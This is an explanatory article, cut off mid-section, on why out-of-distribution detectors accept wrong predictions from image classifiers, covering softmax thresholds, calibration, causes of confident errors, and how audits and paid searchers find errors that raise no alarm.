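# Wrong predictions that an out-of-distribution detector accepts: bug, developer report or training data?

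## Classifiers, detectors and wrong predictions that are let through

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it may sort photographs by the animal they show or medical scans by diagnosis. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their outputs through many steps of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights. In training, an algorithm runs the network on correctly labeled examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs match most of the labels. The list of classes doesn't grow after training, so a network trained on cats, dogs and trucks will assign a photograph of an airplane to one of those three classes.

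Partly for this reason, many deployed networks run beside a detector, also called a monitor or supervisor, which scores each input and rejects those it judges unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) says that after a rejection, a person can intervene, the system can switch to a safe fallback, or developers can update the data and the model. These responses depend on the detector rejecting the input. Some inputs pass the detector but still receive the wrong label. These wrong predictions are called accepted errors, and nothing marks them as doubtful.

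### What counts as in-distribution

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, described by which kinds of input it produces and how often. An in-distribution input comes from this source. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind the network did not learn from. It may belong to a class the network never learned, which researchers call a semantic shift, or show a familiar class under conditions absent from training, which they call a covariate shift. For example, using a network at night after training it on daytime images is a covariate shift. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives a similar range of inputs for detectors to catch: new object categories, unexpected environmental conditions and sensor corruption.

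*COOkeD* (2025) uses a narrower definition of out-of-distribution. It counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, arguing that a classifier should be able to handle them. If a classifier misreads a night-time photograph of a dog, the failure is then the classifier's alone, whereas under the wider definition it is also the detector's.

Even with a settled definition, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is hard to locate. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs step by step and measured one network's accuracy. It fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step is obviously the point where the photographs become OOD. Researchers usually avoid this problem by adopting a convention. They treat held-out test images from the training collection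 as in-distribution, and they take OOD inputs from another dataset or make them by distorting images.

A traffic-sign reader built for Europe gives a more concrete picture. Hodge and colleagues describe three signs that it might misread:

- a Chinese sign, which lies outside the conditions the system was built for;
- a rare European sign with only a handful of training images;
- a sign that the training data did contain but that the network failed to learn, because of how developers configured the training.

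Hodge and colleagues call all three out-of-distribution relative to the model, but by the definitions above only the Chinese sign clearly is. The training data contained the other two, even if only in small numbers, so a detector that accepts them has not misjudged which distribution they came from.

### From a score to a decision

A detector needs a number to act on. The simplest comes from the network itself. For each class the network computes a raw value, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the value for class k is

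$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest softmax probability, and that probability is the usual confidence score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using this maximum softmax probability to flag both wrong predictions and OOD inputs in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

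For one photograph, the network for cats, dogs and trucks outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the softmax values are 0.94 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.02 for truck (they sum to 1.01 because of rounding). The prediction is "cat", and its score, the maximum softmax probability, is 0.94. For a second photograph, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, which give softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is again "cat", with a score of 0.67.

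The detector accepts an input if its score is at least a threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) used τ = 0.9 for a softmax monitor. At that threshold, the detector accepts the first photograph and rejects the second. Because the decision depends only on the score, the detector would accept an airplane as a cat if the airplane produced logits of 4, 1 and 0.

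Researchers commonly set τ so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) describes this convention. Others choose the threshold that gives the best balance on a trial mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) did this for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The best threshold on the maximum softmax probability was 0.952 when the OOD inputs were photographs from a sister collection, and 0.766 when they were handwritten digits. A threshold tuned on one kind of OOD input can therefore be wrong for another, and developers seldom know in advance which kind the detector will receive.

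Other detectors apply a threshold to a different score. Some measure how far the network's internal values for an input lie from those typical of the predicted class; others are separate models. Li, Sha and colleagues also tested pairs of scores, one for whether the input is in-distribution and one for whether the prediction is right, and accepted a prediction only if both scores passed their thresholds. The pairs did better than single scores, though the gain was small for OOD inputs that resemble the training classes. The maximum softmax probability alone remained a strong baseline in their comparison.

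### What the confidence score is worth

A score of 0.94 means a 94% chance of being right only if the network is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a calibrated network as one where, for example, about 80 of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. The larger networks of 2017 were overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that the newer image networks they tested tend to be underconfident on in-distribution inputs. This is an average, so individual wrong predictions can still have very high scores. They also found that confidence generally rises relative to accuracy as inputs move away from the training distribution, although much less in the newer networks.

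A detector can work with uncalibrated scores as long as correct predictions score higher than wrong ones, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they usually do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a randomly chosen correct prediction outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 97% of the time. The figure was 93% on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100.

The overlap is still large enough to matter. Wrong predictions had an average score of 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100, and the MNIST network gave random noise a score of 91%. A wrong prediction with a high score is called a high-confidence error, or an "unknown unknown" in older papers. If the detector accepts only inputs whose maximum softmax probability is above a high threshold, every error it accepts is a high-confidence error. Other kinds of detector can accept low-confidence errors or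 reject high-confidence ones.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Deciding that a prediction is wrong requires a reference answer. In most work, this comes from a human oracle, a person or panel whose label counts as correct. Given that label, each input falls into one of four cells.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | The system uses a correct answer | The system discards a correct answer |
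| **Prediction wrong** | Accepted error, no alarm | The alarm stops a wrong answer |

The upper right cell costs usefulness and the lower left cell costs safety. Moving the threshold trades one against the other.

The lower left cell contains two kinds of accepted error. An in-distribution error is a wrong prediction on an input from the training distribution, which the detector was right to accept. A missed OOD input is one that the detector should have rejected. Li, Sha and colleagues count the two separately and then add them together as "false accepts", because both mislead an operator who relies on the output. They count every accepted OOD input as a failure. This is clearly right for unknown classes, where no available label is correct. It is harsher for covariate shift, where the network may classify a dim photograph of a dog correctly and accepting it does no harm.

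The clearest in-distribution errors are those a network makes on images it was trained on, since these cannot be unfamiliar to it. One network in the study by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

### A worked example

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 9,500 are in-distribution and 500 belong to classes the network never learned. The network classifies 96% of the in-distribution inputs correctly, which makes 9,120 correct predictions and 380 wrong ones. It is wrong on all 500 unknown-class inputs. The detector accepts 95% of the correct predictions, 80% of the 380 wrong ones and 30% of the unknown-class inputs.

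| Inputs | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, prediction right | 8,664 | 456 | 9,120 |
| In-distribution, prediction wrong | 304 | 76 | 380 |
| Unknown class, prediction wrong | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| **All** | **9,118** | **882** | **10,000** |

The detector accepts 454 wrong predictions (the 304 and the 150), which is about 5% of the 9,118 inputs it accepts. Without a detector the error rate would have been 8.8%, so the detector is useful. But the 454 are slightly more than half of the network's 880 errors, and someone who reviews only the alarms will miss them. That reviewer will find the other 426 errors among 882 alarms, more than half of which concern correct predictions.

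A perfect detector would accept every in-distribution input and reject all others, including the 150 OOD inputs that the imperfect detector missed. It would still accept the 304 in-distribution errors, because an OOD detector should accept in-distribution inputs. For the same reason, it would also accept the 76 wrong predictions that the imperfect detector had stopped. That makes 380 errors among 9,500 accepted inputs, so a perfect detector would only reduce the error rate from 5% to 4%.

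Guérin and colleagues ran this thought experiment on real data, simulating a perfect OOD detector for two network designs on 27 mixtures of in-distribution and OOD images. The detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors when the OOD images came from unknown classes, and a smaller share when they were distorted images. The share depends heavily on the mixture. In the example above, where only one input in twenty comes from an unknown class, the perfect detector catches 500 of 880 errors, or 57%. Guérin and colleagues propose judging a detector by whether it rejects wrong predictions, whatever the origin of the input. In the example, a detector that was perfect by this standard would accept all 9,120 correct predictions and reject all 880 errors.

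The example assumes that the detector accepts 30% of inputs from unknown classes, which is optimistic for hard material. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With thresholds that accept 95% of in-distribution images, detectors based on the networks' output scores let through more than 60% of OOD images on average. Results also vary widely with the test set. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the network that does best on other OOD datasets lets through 21.2% of their OOD images and 65.0% of those in the new benchmark. At 65%, the example's missed OOD inputs would rise from 150 to 325. Together with the 304 in-distribution errors, which don't change, that makes 629 accepted errors, or 6.8% of accepted inputs.

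### Three responses

Once someone has found an accepted error, three responses are open.

1. Call it a bug in the network, that is, a defect in the product and not merely a miss of the kind any statistical system makes.
2. Send it to the developers, who can look for the fault, the underlying cause that may be producing many similar errors, and decide whether to change the network, the detector or the conditions of use.
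3. Have a human oracle label the input and use it for retraining, which changes the network's weights by further training on new examples, alone or together with the old ones.

These can be combined. A developer who receives a report may conclude that it shows a bug and retrain the network to fix it, or may retrain without deciding whether it is a bug. The two kinds of accepted error also need different labelling work. Each of the 304 in-distribution errors has a correct label on the network's existing list. The 150 unknown-class inputs have none, so a team must add a class for them, train the detector to reject them, or leave them out of the training data.

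Lukina and colleagues built a system that automates part of this. When a monitor raises a warning, a person supplies the correct label, and the system retrains the network once it has enough examples of a new class. The person receives an input only after a warning, so in the example the system would collect labels for the 882 rejected inputs and for none of the 454 accepted errors.

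## Why a detector accepts inputs the network gets wrong

An OOD detector flags unfamiliar inputs, but an operator needs a warning about wrong predictions. OOD detectors are useful because unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions often occur together, but they don't always.

### Familiar inputs and correct predictions

Guérin and colleagues define the difference exactly. Let f be the network, X the set of all possible inputs, and Ω(x) the correct label of an input x. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is correct:

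$$D_f = \{x \in X : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Let D_ID be the set of in-distribution inputs. A perfect OOD detector accepts exactly the inputs in D_ID, whereas a perfect error detector accepts exactly those in D_f. D_ID depends only on the task and the training data, so two networks trained on the same photographs share it, but their model scopes will usually differ because they make different mistakes.

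The two sets come apart in two ways:

- An input can lie inside the model scope but outside the in-distribution set. The network classifies a very dim photograph of a dog correctly, and a perfect OOD detector rejects it anyway. This cannot happen with unknown classes.
- An input can lie inside the in-distribution set but outside the model scope. This is an in-distribution error, and a perfect OOD detector accepts it.

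In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They separate three checks: whether the aircraft is within the conditions the system was built for, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the network's behavior suggests a failure. An image taken in permitted weather that looks like the training images passes the first two checks even if the network misses the runway. Dario and colleagues add that such inputs are much harder to identify in advance than inputs outside the operating conditions.

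### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues measured how far the two sets differ in practice. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. They paired each collection with nine OOD datasets: three with unknown classes, three with test images that they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Testing two network designs on the resulting 27 OOD datasets gave 54 scenarios.

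Across the 18 scenarios with unknown classes, a simulated perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share in the scenarios with altered images or adversarial attacks.

A formula shows how strongly the 7% depends on the mix of inputs. Let π be the share of inputs from unknown classes and e the network's error rate on in-distribution inputs. The perfect detector's recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejects, is then

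$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) used the same pretrained networks and reports their accuracies. DenseNet's error rates are 7% on CIFAR-10, 12% on SVHN and 27% on CIFAR-100. With these rates, the formula gives the recall of a perfect OOD detector for different mixes.

| Training data (error rate) | 50% unknown-class inputs | 20% | 5% | 1% |
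|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (7%) | 93% | 78% | 43% | 13% |
| SVHN (12%) | 89% | 68% | 30% | 8% |
| CIFAR-100 (27%) | 79% | 48% | 16% | 4% |

With error rates like these, recall reaches around 90% only if unknown classes are very common among the inputs. An operator who seldom meets them should expect much lower recall. The detector then has fewer unknown-class errors to catch, so in-distribution errors make up most of the total, even though the network is no worse on familiar inputs.

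Rejecting altered images also discards correct predictions. One network had an accuracy of 93.7% on the original test photographs and 55.2% on brightened copies. On 100 originals and 100 copies, it would make an average of 6.3 errors on the originals and 44.8 on the copies. A perfect OOD detector rejects every copy and accepts every original, so it would catch 88% of the errors, but more than half of the predictions it discards would be correct.

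Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios and found that the ranking by OOD detection differed from the ranking by error detection. One detector, Outside-the-Box, records the range of internal values that each class produced in training and rejects inputs outside that range. It caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from the OOD results. A developer who chooses a detector by its OOD results may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

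### Newer detectors against the softmax score

If OOD detection and error detection differ, progress on one may not improve the other. Three large comparisons tested this, and in all of them the maximum softmax probability was competitive with much more elaborate scores.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from four research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. They measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, on data that included wildlife photographs and tissue images. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across all the tests. OOD methods did best mainly when the inputs came from unknown classes that look very different from the training classes.

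Their results for the Mahalanobis distance show how narrow that advantage can be. This score measures how far the network's internal values for an input are from each class's average, adjusted for how much those values normally vary. When a network for house numbers received ordinary photographs, the average error rate was 4.9% with the Mahalanobis distance and 5.3% with softmax. On familiar wildlife photographs, it was 18.8% with the Mahalanobis distance and 8.6% with softmax.

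In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) compared five detection scores on a range of ImageNet networks. Softmax accepted the smallest share of misclassified in-distribution images on every network, although no score was always best for unknown classes. Errors were generally easier to catch in more accurate networks. However, the detectors accepted a larger share of errors from one network trained with a newer recipe, even though it was more accurate than many of the others.

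A third comparison shows how a detector can seem to improve while catching fewer errors. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside the standard ImageNet list and checked them by hand to exclude any that belonged to a known class. They tested nine scores on 13 networks. One score, Max-Logit, uses the largest logit instead of the largest softmax probability.

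| Task | Softmax | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate known classes from unknown classes | 79.8 | 80.5 |
| Separate correct predictions from wrong ones | 86.9 | 84.1 |

The numbers are AUROC values, in percent. For the second task, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50 is no better than guessing.

Yang and colleagues found one cause for both differences. Max-Logit ranked unknown-class images about the same as softmax did, but it ranked misclassified in-distribution images higher. This improves the result in the first task, where those images count as in-distribution, but for someone relying on the predictions, it means the detector accepts more wrong ones.

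A detector can accept a wrong prediction because its score does not measure whether the prediction is correct. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that a distance score tests whether an input's internal values are far from those seen in training, while a softmax score tests whether the network is undecided between its classes. An error can pass both tests. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The internal values for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since nothing in training had required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 54, barely above guessing.

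### Where this stands in 2026

OOD detectors used on their own still mostly trail softmax at catching errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 19 existing scores on ImageNet networks with distorted and unusual photographs. On a widely used vision transformer, softmax reached an AUROC of 85 and the Mahalanobis distance reached 42, so the distance rated errors as more trustworthy than correct predictions more than half the time. The gap was smaller on another network, 85 against 81. *ShiftGuard* (2026) likewise reports a distance score about ten points below softmax.

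The more promising results come from adding information to softmax. Shin and Kim start with the last layer of the vision transformer, which describes each image by 768 numbers. Softmax turns these numbers into a single confidence score, which most small changes to them barely affect. Even a distance over all 768 numbers mostly measures how well the classes separate, which softmax already reflects.

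Their detector, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbor among training images of the predicted class, and it combines this distance with the softmax score. An image that looks unusual for its predicted class gets a lower combined score even when its softmax score is high.

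CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests on Shin and Kim's main measure, but the margins were small. Average AUROC rose from 85.4 to 85.5 on the vision transformer, and from 83.2 to 84.1 on a network whose softmax scores were weaker. A combination can also do worse than softmax alone. In *ShiftGuard*, a score that added distance to two confidence measures did about four points worse.

Training choices can also improve OOD detection while making wrong predictions harder to catch. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 and improved the detection of handwritten digits as OOD, but it made the softmax score worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy and OOD detection would have chosen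 the CutMix network.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch a confident error when the network's internal values for the input are all typical of the wrong class. No score computed from those values can reliably distinguish such an error from a correct prediction.

### Fitting the detector without misclassified samples

Many detectors learn what is normal from the network's training data, which includes images that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues argue that these images should not count as normal, because a detector that treats them as normal will accept similar errors later.

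Outside-the-Box shows this effect. For each class, it draws the smallest box that contains the internal values of the training images. Suppose one of those values lies between 2 and 5 for every correctly classified cat, but is −1 for a single misclassified cat. The box then stretches from −1 to 5, so the detector accepts a later input with a value of 0, even though that is outside the range of the correctly classified cats.

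Guérin and colleagues fitted this detector with and without the misclassified images. Leaving them out raised mean recall of errors over the 54 scenarios from 0.75 to 0.77, so the detector would stop about 20 more of every 1,000 errors. Precision, the share of rejected predictions that are wrong, fell slightly but still rounded to 0.68.

The gain was modest but consistent across scenarios, and the step takes almost no extra work because developers already know which training images the network gets wrong. The evidence covers only one detector. Guérin and colleagues chose it because it needs no threshold, and they expect the same step to help when developers set thresholds for other detectors. CANARY follows the same practice and stores only correctly classified training images.

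### Causes that more data can remove

A better detector would not explain why the network was wrong. Some errors occur because the training data lacks relevant examples. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates errors in the network's probabilities from errors in how the confidence score ranks predictions. When the probabilities come closer to the truth, the softmax score also tends to rank predictions better. Adding the right examples can therefore prevent some errors and make others easier to reject.

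A network can get an input wrong because it belongs to a subgroup that is rare in the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe a rare European traffic sign with only a handful of training images. If a rare design makes up 10 of 10,000 training signs, a network that gets all ten wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to make it learn them. The detector may still accept the rare sign because the sign shares its shape and colors with common ones.

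Jaeger and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which a subgroup is missing from training. For example, a network might learn "ape" from some species and then be tested on others. With softmax, the average error rate among accepted predictions on one ImageNet-based collection rose from 0.8% for familiar subgroups to 17.5% for missing ones. The missing subgroups are OOD, so the result does not directly measure in-distribution errors, but it shows how badly both the network and the detector can perform without training examples of a subgroup.

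The remedy is to collect more examples of the subgroup. Collecting signs at random is slow. If one sign in 1,000 has the rare design, a team needs about 500,000 random signs to get 500 with that design.

A network can learn to rely on a misleading cue. Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. The network can do well by using the background, but it then labels a cow on a beach "camel" with high confidence, even though a few such photographs occur in the training distribution. The detector will probably accept the photograph, because the sand produces values inside the network like those that real camels produce.

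The same mechanism applies to OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of an airplane that happens to have the features a network uses to tell cats from dogs. The network may then confidently classify the airplane as a cat or a dog.

More data removes the shortcut only if it breaks the link between background and class, as photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass would. Another million photographs with the usual backgrounds would leave the shortcut as useful as before.

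### Causes that more data reduces only in part

**Wrong training labels.** Yang and colleagues note that human labelers sometimes confuse violins and violas, which look almost identical unless someone can compare their sizes side by side. If labelers marked 60% of the violas in a training set as violins, a network that learned these labels well would call a typical viola a violin, and a detector fitted to the same data would accept it as a normal violin.

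Adding data helps when the labeling mistakes are random. If 5% of cat photographs have arbitrary wrong labels, the other 95% still outweigh them, and a larger collection makes this majority more reliable. But if labelers keep making the same mistake, the network only learns it more precisely from more data, and human reviewers have to find and correct the labels.

With an **adversarial change**, an attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person still sees the original object, but the network gives a different answer with high confidence. A simplified calculation shows how small changes add up. Suppose the photograph from the earlier example, with logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, consists of 3,072 color values between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the gap between the logits changes by 0.05, on average, for each unit of change in one color value.

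If the attacker shifts every value by only 0.04, always in the direction that favors "dog", the gap moves by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.04, or about 6.1. "Dog" now leads by 3.1 instead of trailing by 3. If we ignore the truck class, the softmax probability of "dog" is about 0.96, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. Real networks are more complex, but some standard attacks follow the same principle.

Unaltered photographs can have a similar effect. Averly and Chao tested a standard network on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that researchers had selected because a classifier mislabeled them with high confidence. The network got none of them right. A softmax detector set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images also accepted 81.5% of these.

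Training on attacked images can make a network harder to fool with similar changes. But the training cannot cover every possible change, and an attacker with access to the retrained network can compute new ones that fool it. With natural photographs like those in ImageNet-A, no attacker is adapting to the retrained network, so additional examples are more likely to help.

### Causes that more data cannot remove

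**Classes that overlap.** Some images do not contain enough information to settle the label. Yang and colleagues give the example of "lakeside" and "basin", two ImageNet categories with many photographs that look interchangeable. Suppose that a network has both classes on its list, and that 60 out of 100 indistinguishable photographs carry the label "lakeside". The best it can do is answer "lakeside" every time and be wrong 40 times. In general, if η(x) is the probability that the first of two labels is correct for input x, no classifier can have an error rate on such inputs below

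$$\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}$$

More photographs would improve the estimate of the 60% but would not reduce the 40 errors. Reducing them requires better information, such as a wider view of the scene. Developers can also merge the two classes if the application does not need to distinguish them.

Whether the detector accepts these errors depends on which score it uses. A well-calibrated network gives such an image a softmax probability of about 0.6, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects it. A distance score may accept it because it is a typical image of a lakeside. This helps explain why softmax is good at catching in-distribution errors, and why OOD tests penalize it for rejecting familiar but ambiguous images.

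A detector can accept inputs the network gets wrong because its threshold is too loose. The usual threshold accepts 95% of all in-distribution inputs, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. Averly and Chao instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ones. This is stricter because wrong predictions tend to have lower scores.

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 in-distribution inputs correctly. Under the usual rule, the detector rejects the 50 inputs with the lowest scores, which might be 10 correct predictions and 40 wrong ones. That leaves 160 accepted errors. Under the stricter rule, it rejects 40 correct predictions and perhaps 100 wrong ones, which leaves 100 accepted errors. The stricter rule therefore rejects 60 more wrong predictions, but also 30 more correct ones. In Averly and Chao's tests, the stricter rule also reduced the number of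 unknown-class images accepted with all five scores, and softmax improved the most.

Choosing a threshold automatically is also risky. Dang and colleagues first selected thresholds by F1, which balances precision and recall. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold rejected every input in the test set. Labeled examples of the inputs a system will receive in use can help developers choose a better threshold, but more training data for the network does not correct a bad one.

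Sometimes no threshold on the stored scores separates correct from wrong predictions well. Jaeger and colleagues found that storing softmax probabilities as standard 32-bit numbers rounds values very close to 1 to exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of one vision transformer's predictions, so the detector could not rank the correct ones among them above the wrong ones. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions from 86 to 95 without changing the network or its training data.

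## How wrong predictions are found when no alarm is raised

For every accepted prediction, right or wrong, the log records an input, a label and a score above the threshold. In the earlier example, nothing in the log distinguishes the 454 accepted errors from the 8,664 correct predictions. Finding the errors requires information from outside the system, such as a person's label, a later event or another model's answer.

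When a wrong prediction raises no alarm, reviewers often look at other inputs instead. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes an arrangement in which a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat only when the model's confidence is low.

### A loop that asks only about warnings

The active monitoring system of Lukina and colleagues is a detailed version of this arrangement. It works in five steps.

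1. Before deployment, the system records the network's internal values for the training examples of each class and groups them into clusters.
2. When a new input arrives, the network predicts a class, and the monitor measures how far the input's internal values lie from the nearest cluster of that class. A distance of 1 corresponds to the edge of the box around the cluster.
3. If the distance is no greater than the threshold for that class, which starts at 1, the system returns the prediction and asks nobody.
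4. If the distance is greater, a person sees the input and supplies the correct label.
5. The system stores the label and checks whether to change the network or the monitor.

In their extended version of the work, Lukina and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of step 4. The input may belong to a new class, which the system adds by retraining once it has enough examples (by default, 5% of the average class size in the original data). The network may have confused two known classes, in which case the system retrains when measured accuracy falls below 95% of its original level. Or the prediction may have been right and the warning false. When fewer than 90% of warnings are justified, the system responds to a false warning by raising the threshold for the predicted class:

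$$d^*_{\text{new}} = d^* + (d - d^*)\,\frac{s^*}{s}$$

Here d* is the old threshold, d is the distance that caused the false warning, s is the number of examples of the class collected so far, and s* is the number the system requires to learn a class. With a threshold of 1, a distance of 1.4, and twice as many examples as required, the new threshold is 1.2.

Lukina and colleagues tested this on five image collections, using networks trained on only half of the classes. On CIFAR-10, 75% of the distance monitor's warnings were justified, compared with 53% for a softmax threshold of 0.9. On traffic signs, softmax did better, with 75% of its warnings justified compared with 67% for the distance monitor.

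All these percentages are precision, which is known because a person labels every input that causes a warning. The loop cannot measure recall, because nobody checks the accepted inputs for errors. In the earlier example, 426 of the 882 warnings concern wrong predictions, so precision is 48%, and it would still be 48% if the detector had accepted ten times as many errors.

The adjustment can even make matters worse. A precision of 48% is far below the 90% target, so the system would raise its thresholds and accept more inputs, including more errors. The loop can correct a monitor that warns too often, but it cannot detect missing warnings. Lukina and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor with fewer warnings may miss new classes, but they prefer to keep false warnings rare.

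One of their baselines avoids the blind spot by ignoring the network's internal values and sending inputs to a person at random, 5% of them in most tests. It was the only strategy that also collected labels for inputs that looked ordinary, but it was an inefficient way to learn new classes. On handwritten digits, it reached only six of the ten classes, while each of the other monitors reached all ten.

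### Auditing accepted inputs at random

In a random audit, a reviewer draws a random sample from the accepted inputs only and labels it. If a share p of the accepted predictions is wrong and the reviewer's labels are right, the audit needs an average of 1/p labels for each error it finds.

| Error rate among accepted inputs | Average labels per error found | Labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
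|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The last column also shows how to interpret an audit that finds no errors. If the error rate is p, the chance of drawing n inputs without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. An auditor who labels 300 inputs and finds no wrong predictions can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. A system that accepts a million predictions a month could still accept about 10,000 wrong ones in that time.

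In the earlier example, where 5% of accepted predictions are wrong, an audit of 300 accepted predictions would find about 15 errors. The estimated error rate would usually fall between 2.5% and 7.5%. That is precise enough to show that the system has a problem, but the audit would miss about 439 of the 454 accepted errors.

Audits take a lot of work when the harmful error is rare. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), consider a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and that the classifier is wrong on 5% of each class. A random sample of 20,000 pages then contains 20 with hate speech, and the classifier passes one of them as harmless. A reviewer who checks only the pages it passed still has to read about 19,000 to find that one.

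In the standard practice that Attenberg and colleagues describe, an auditor divides the range of confidence scores into equal bands and draws the same number of pages from each. This sample includes more low-confidence predictions than a plain random sample, so it finds more errors, but a stricter threshold would have stopped most of them. The raw count also overstates the error rate, so the auditor has to weight each band by its actual share of the predictions.

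### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people to look for the classifier's mistakes. In their first design, workers recruited online submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that trusted reviewers judged to be misclassified.

This design failed because workers had to wait between a few minutes and several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Attenberg and colleagues then showed them the classifier's answer immediately. This created a new problem, because the easiest mistakes to find were harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hate speech, while the serious mistakes were hate speech that it classified as harmless. Some workers also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

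The final design had a separate task for each direction of error. It also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, paying the full 50 cents for a mistake made with nearly 100% confidence and less for one made with lower confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among pages sampled by confidence band | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

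The errors that workers found were also more severe. In a quarter of them, the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors from the sample were close calls. Attenberg and colleagues also report that the workers' finds formed coherent areas that the classifier missed, not just isolated oddities.

The comparison counts only submitted pages, and a worker may look at many pages before submitting one, so the percentages do not show that paid searching is three times cheaper. Workers also chose pages from the open web because they expected the classifier to fail on them, so 27% is not an estimate of the error rate in use. The deployed system may rarely receive pages like some of these. The method is better suited to finding unfamiliar kinds of error than to measuring how common they are.

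Later projects used the same approach for images and gave searchers more guidance. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that offered participants incentives to find misclassified photographs in a large existing collection. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) proposes learning simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then presenting those rules to workers as a challenge. For example, a searcher who knows that a model treats light fur as a sign of a cat has a good idea of which photographs to try.

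### Searching where errors cluster

People who are paid to search for a classifier's errors have to guess where it is weak. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) instead presents an algorithm that selects the inputs to check, so a person only has to label them. The algorithm needs a pool of inputs with the classifier's predictions and confidence scores, but no access to the classifier's internals or training data.

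In their main example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats may go by color and confidently label a white dog "cat". The operator chooses a critical class, here "cat", and keeps only the inputs that the classifier assigned to it with a confidence above 0.65. A softmax detector with that threshold would accept these inputs.

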